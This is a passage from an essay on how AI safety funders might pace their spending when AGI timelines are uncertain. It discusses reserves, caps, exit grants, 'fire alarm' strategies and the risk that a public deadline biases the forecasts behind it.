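If money is useless once AGI exists, spending too slowly is probably a worse mistake than spending too fast. Suppose the good done by a year's grants is proportional to the square root of the amount spent, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The funder that planned for five years and then cut its spending achieves 7 percent less than if it had known from the start that it had ten. The funder that planned for ten years but had only five achieves 25 percent less than if it had known. However, the first funder's loss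 is 7 percent only if it notices its mistake in year three. If it spent everything by year five and AGI came in year ten, it would achieve 33 percent less.

This calculation makes fast spending look better than it is, because it ignores the damage that a 68 percent cut would do to grantees. Research groups would close and their staff would take other jobs, so restoring the money would not be enough to restore the field. It also treats every year as equally important. If researchers can learn much more from the systems built just before AGI, running short of money in the last few years is worse than it appears here.

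If money remains useful after AGI, the slow spender may come out ahead. It still has $561 million to use when money might do the most good, while the fast spender has given up that chance. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* shows how much depends on this assumption. In its simple model, where the best spending rate never exceeded about 5 percent a year, donors benefit from whatever money they have left after a safe AGI arrives. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and the best plan was then to spend far more each decade, sometimes everything at once. Tristan Cook, who helped build a different model of the same choice, guesses that money probably will not be useful after AGI and therefore favours giving more aggressively.

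The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that funders should consider how much difference their resources could make if AGI arrives on a given date, as well as how likely that date is. If AGI is two years away, a grant to start a new research institute may achieve almost nothing, however urgent the situation is. A funder might reasonably plan for a later date, when its money would still matter, even if an earlier one is more likely.

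Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has come closest to comparing AI donors with limited-life foundations. In a conversation with Alexander Berger in Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich argued that if AGI will bring abundance in 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need philanthropy afterwards, so donors who believe this should give much faster now. Julius Rosenwald also thought later generations would need less help, though he was relying on their ability and humanity rather than on machines.

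Reich was not confident that donors would follow their own reasoning. He said that even after public campaigns for generosity, the wealthy had tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Wealth advisers were also encouraging Anthropic employees to use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors the full tax benefit immediately but have no minimum payout. Berger was less worried because he understood that these funds pay out about 20 percent a year on average. Reich replied that the average can hide accounts that nobody touches for decades.

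Acting on Reich's argument is less risky for a health funder than for an AI safety funder. If abundance comes late, a health funder that spent everything early has still paid for sick people's treatment when they needed it. AI safety research has to continue until AGI arrives, so if AGI comes late, a funder that spent everything early cannot pay for the last few years of research.

### Controlling the money when the date can move

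Atlantic's caps on cash payments would work for an AI safety funder too, because each cap covers a single year and the board can change it when the forecast changes. Promised grants are harder to adjust. If the five-year funder had promised $300 million of its $429 million when the forecast moved to year ten, it would have about $129 million left for everything else. It would therefore need to limit its promises as well as its payments. If the forecast moved closer, a cap would delay urgent spending unless somebody had the authority to raise the cap quickly.

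Liquid assets are more valuable when the end date is uncertain. Atlantic could move everything into cash by the end of 2016 because it knew when its grantmaking would stop. An AI safety funder cannot know when its last two years have begun, so it always needs some cash. A reserve of $260 million would let the ten-year funder double its spending for two years at short notice. If the reserve earned 2 percent instead of 5, it would cost $7.8 million a year, or 6 percent of the annual payment. The funder would bear that cost for longer if AGI came late, but without a reserve it might be unable to respond at all if AGI came early.

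A limit on overhead, like the Gates Foundation's $1.25 billion cap on operating costs, works less well for a funder planning around a forecast. It suits a foundation that can reduce its staff on a timetable. A funder that cut staff because it expected AGI in 2030 would struggle to rebuild the team if its forecast moved to 2036. A tight limit would also stop it from hiring if the forecast moved earlier and it had to give away money faster.

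Reich said in the Asterisk discussion that Silicon Valley donors want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. The Bechtel foundation's growth from nine employees to 40 fits his view. His solution is for several donors to give through a shared organisation such as Berger's Coefficient Giving. This would help when the forecast date moves, since a donor could spend faster or slower without hiring or dismissing anyone. But if many donors rely on one organisation's forecast and it is wrong, they will all mistime their spending.

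### What to promise grantees

A funder that makes exit grants assumes it knows when it will leave. If AGI comes later than expected, grantees will have received their last money while their work is still needed, and some will have few other funders to ask. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, because an outside evaluator must be credibly independent of the companies it examines. If AGI comes earlier than expected, a grant meant to support an organisation for three more years may be of little use.

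Ivan March (2026), who supports spending down, warns that for every foundation that closes well, many more leave damage behind. An AI safety funder could reduce the harm by promising a fixed period of notice, such as Brainerd's year, instead of a fixed leaving date. To guarantee all its grantees another year of money, the ten-year funder would need to keep about $130 million committed at any time, which it could afford without knowing when AGI will arrive.

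Large final grants are riskier when the closing date depends on a forecast. A funder that saves a third of its money for large grants at the end, as Atlantic did with some of its late commitments, may find that AGI arrives before it can make them. If AGI arrives later than forecast, the money will already be spent or held by grantees who may no longer have the best use for it. Unrestricted grants reduce this second problem because grantees can save some of the money or change their plans.

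Cook's model suggests another approach, in which funders wait for a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is close, and then spend everything they have left. This works only if the alarm leaves enough time. Metaculus forecasters put the median gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at 28 months, with a one in four chance that it would be less than eight and a half months. A funder could expand existing organisations in 28 months, but in eight it could do little more than pay them to work faster. Funders would therefore have to support those organisations long before the alarm.

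A funder is best protected against AGI arriving later than expected if a lasting institution takes over its costs. The universities that took over Whitaker's departments kept paying for them whether or not biomedical engineering developed as the foundation had hoped. A university that hires a professor of AI safety would likewise keep paying the salary if AGI came ten years later than the funder expected. This approach works badly if AGI comes early, because universities are slow to create posts and professors take years to train students.

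No single kind of grant protects a funder against both mistakes. A reader of *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* favours projects that remain valuable whether AGI comes soon or late. An established research group with room to hire is more likely to meet that standard than a new building or a six-month campaign.

### Would people defend the deadline?

A public deadline could distort the forecast behind it. Suppose a funder announces that it will spend everything by 2031 because it expects AGI then. It hires people who agree and makes large grants on that basis. In 2029, new evidence points to 2036. Accepting the evidence would mean a cut like the 68 percent one in the first example, so the grantees and the staff who chose them would have reason to defend the old date.

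There could also be pressure to push the forecast later, because employees whose jobs end in 2031 have a reason to argue that AGI is further off. Even without a forecast to dispute, some of the trustees Ostrower interviewed looked for legal ways around their own closing dates.

No main AI safety funder has committed to an end date, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if one did. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project admitted in August that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views when they chose numbers for their model, although most of them had tried not to look at the results first. But Kokotajlo, whose best-known work is "AI 2027", has publicly moved his dates both later and earlier. Changing a date would be harder for a funder with hundreds of salaries depending on it than for a forecaster, who risks only some embarrassment.

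Forecasters also learn from one another. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and another researcher about how fast AI is improving, and the project gives some weight to the predictions of people at AI companies. If forecasters began to treat a major funder's deadline as evidence too, the funder could be relying on a consensus it had helped create.

The record of closed foundations only partly supports the usual reply that a deadline forces people to make choices they would otherwise put off. Those foundations often planned late, and the Bezos Earth Fund is far behind schedule to meet its public deadline.

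Markey's deadline forced universities to make a choice because they believed the trust would close. A deadline based on a forecast would be less convincing, since grantees would expect the funder to extend it if AGI came later than predicted. Many of MAVA's grantees doubted that the family's money would stop, even though the closing date was fixed.

A funder could avoid much of this by using the forecasts once, to choose an end date, and then keeping to it. If it decided in 2026 to spend everything by the end of 2033, its staff and grantees would gain nothing by defending a forecast, and universities could rely on the date as they relied on Markey's. The funder could not slow its spending if AGI turned out to be 20 years away, but it could still speed up if AGI seemed closer, provided it had kept enough money in cash and had not promised the rest.
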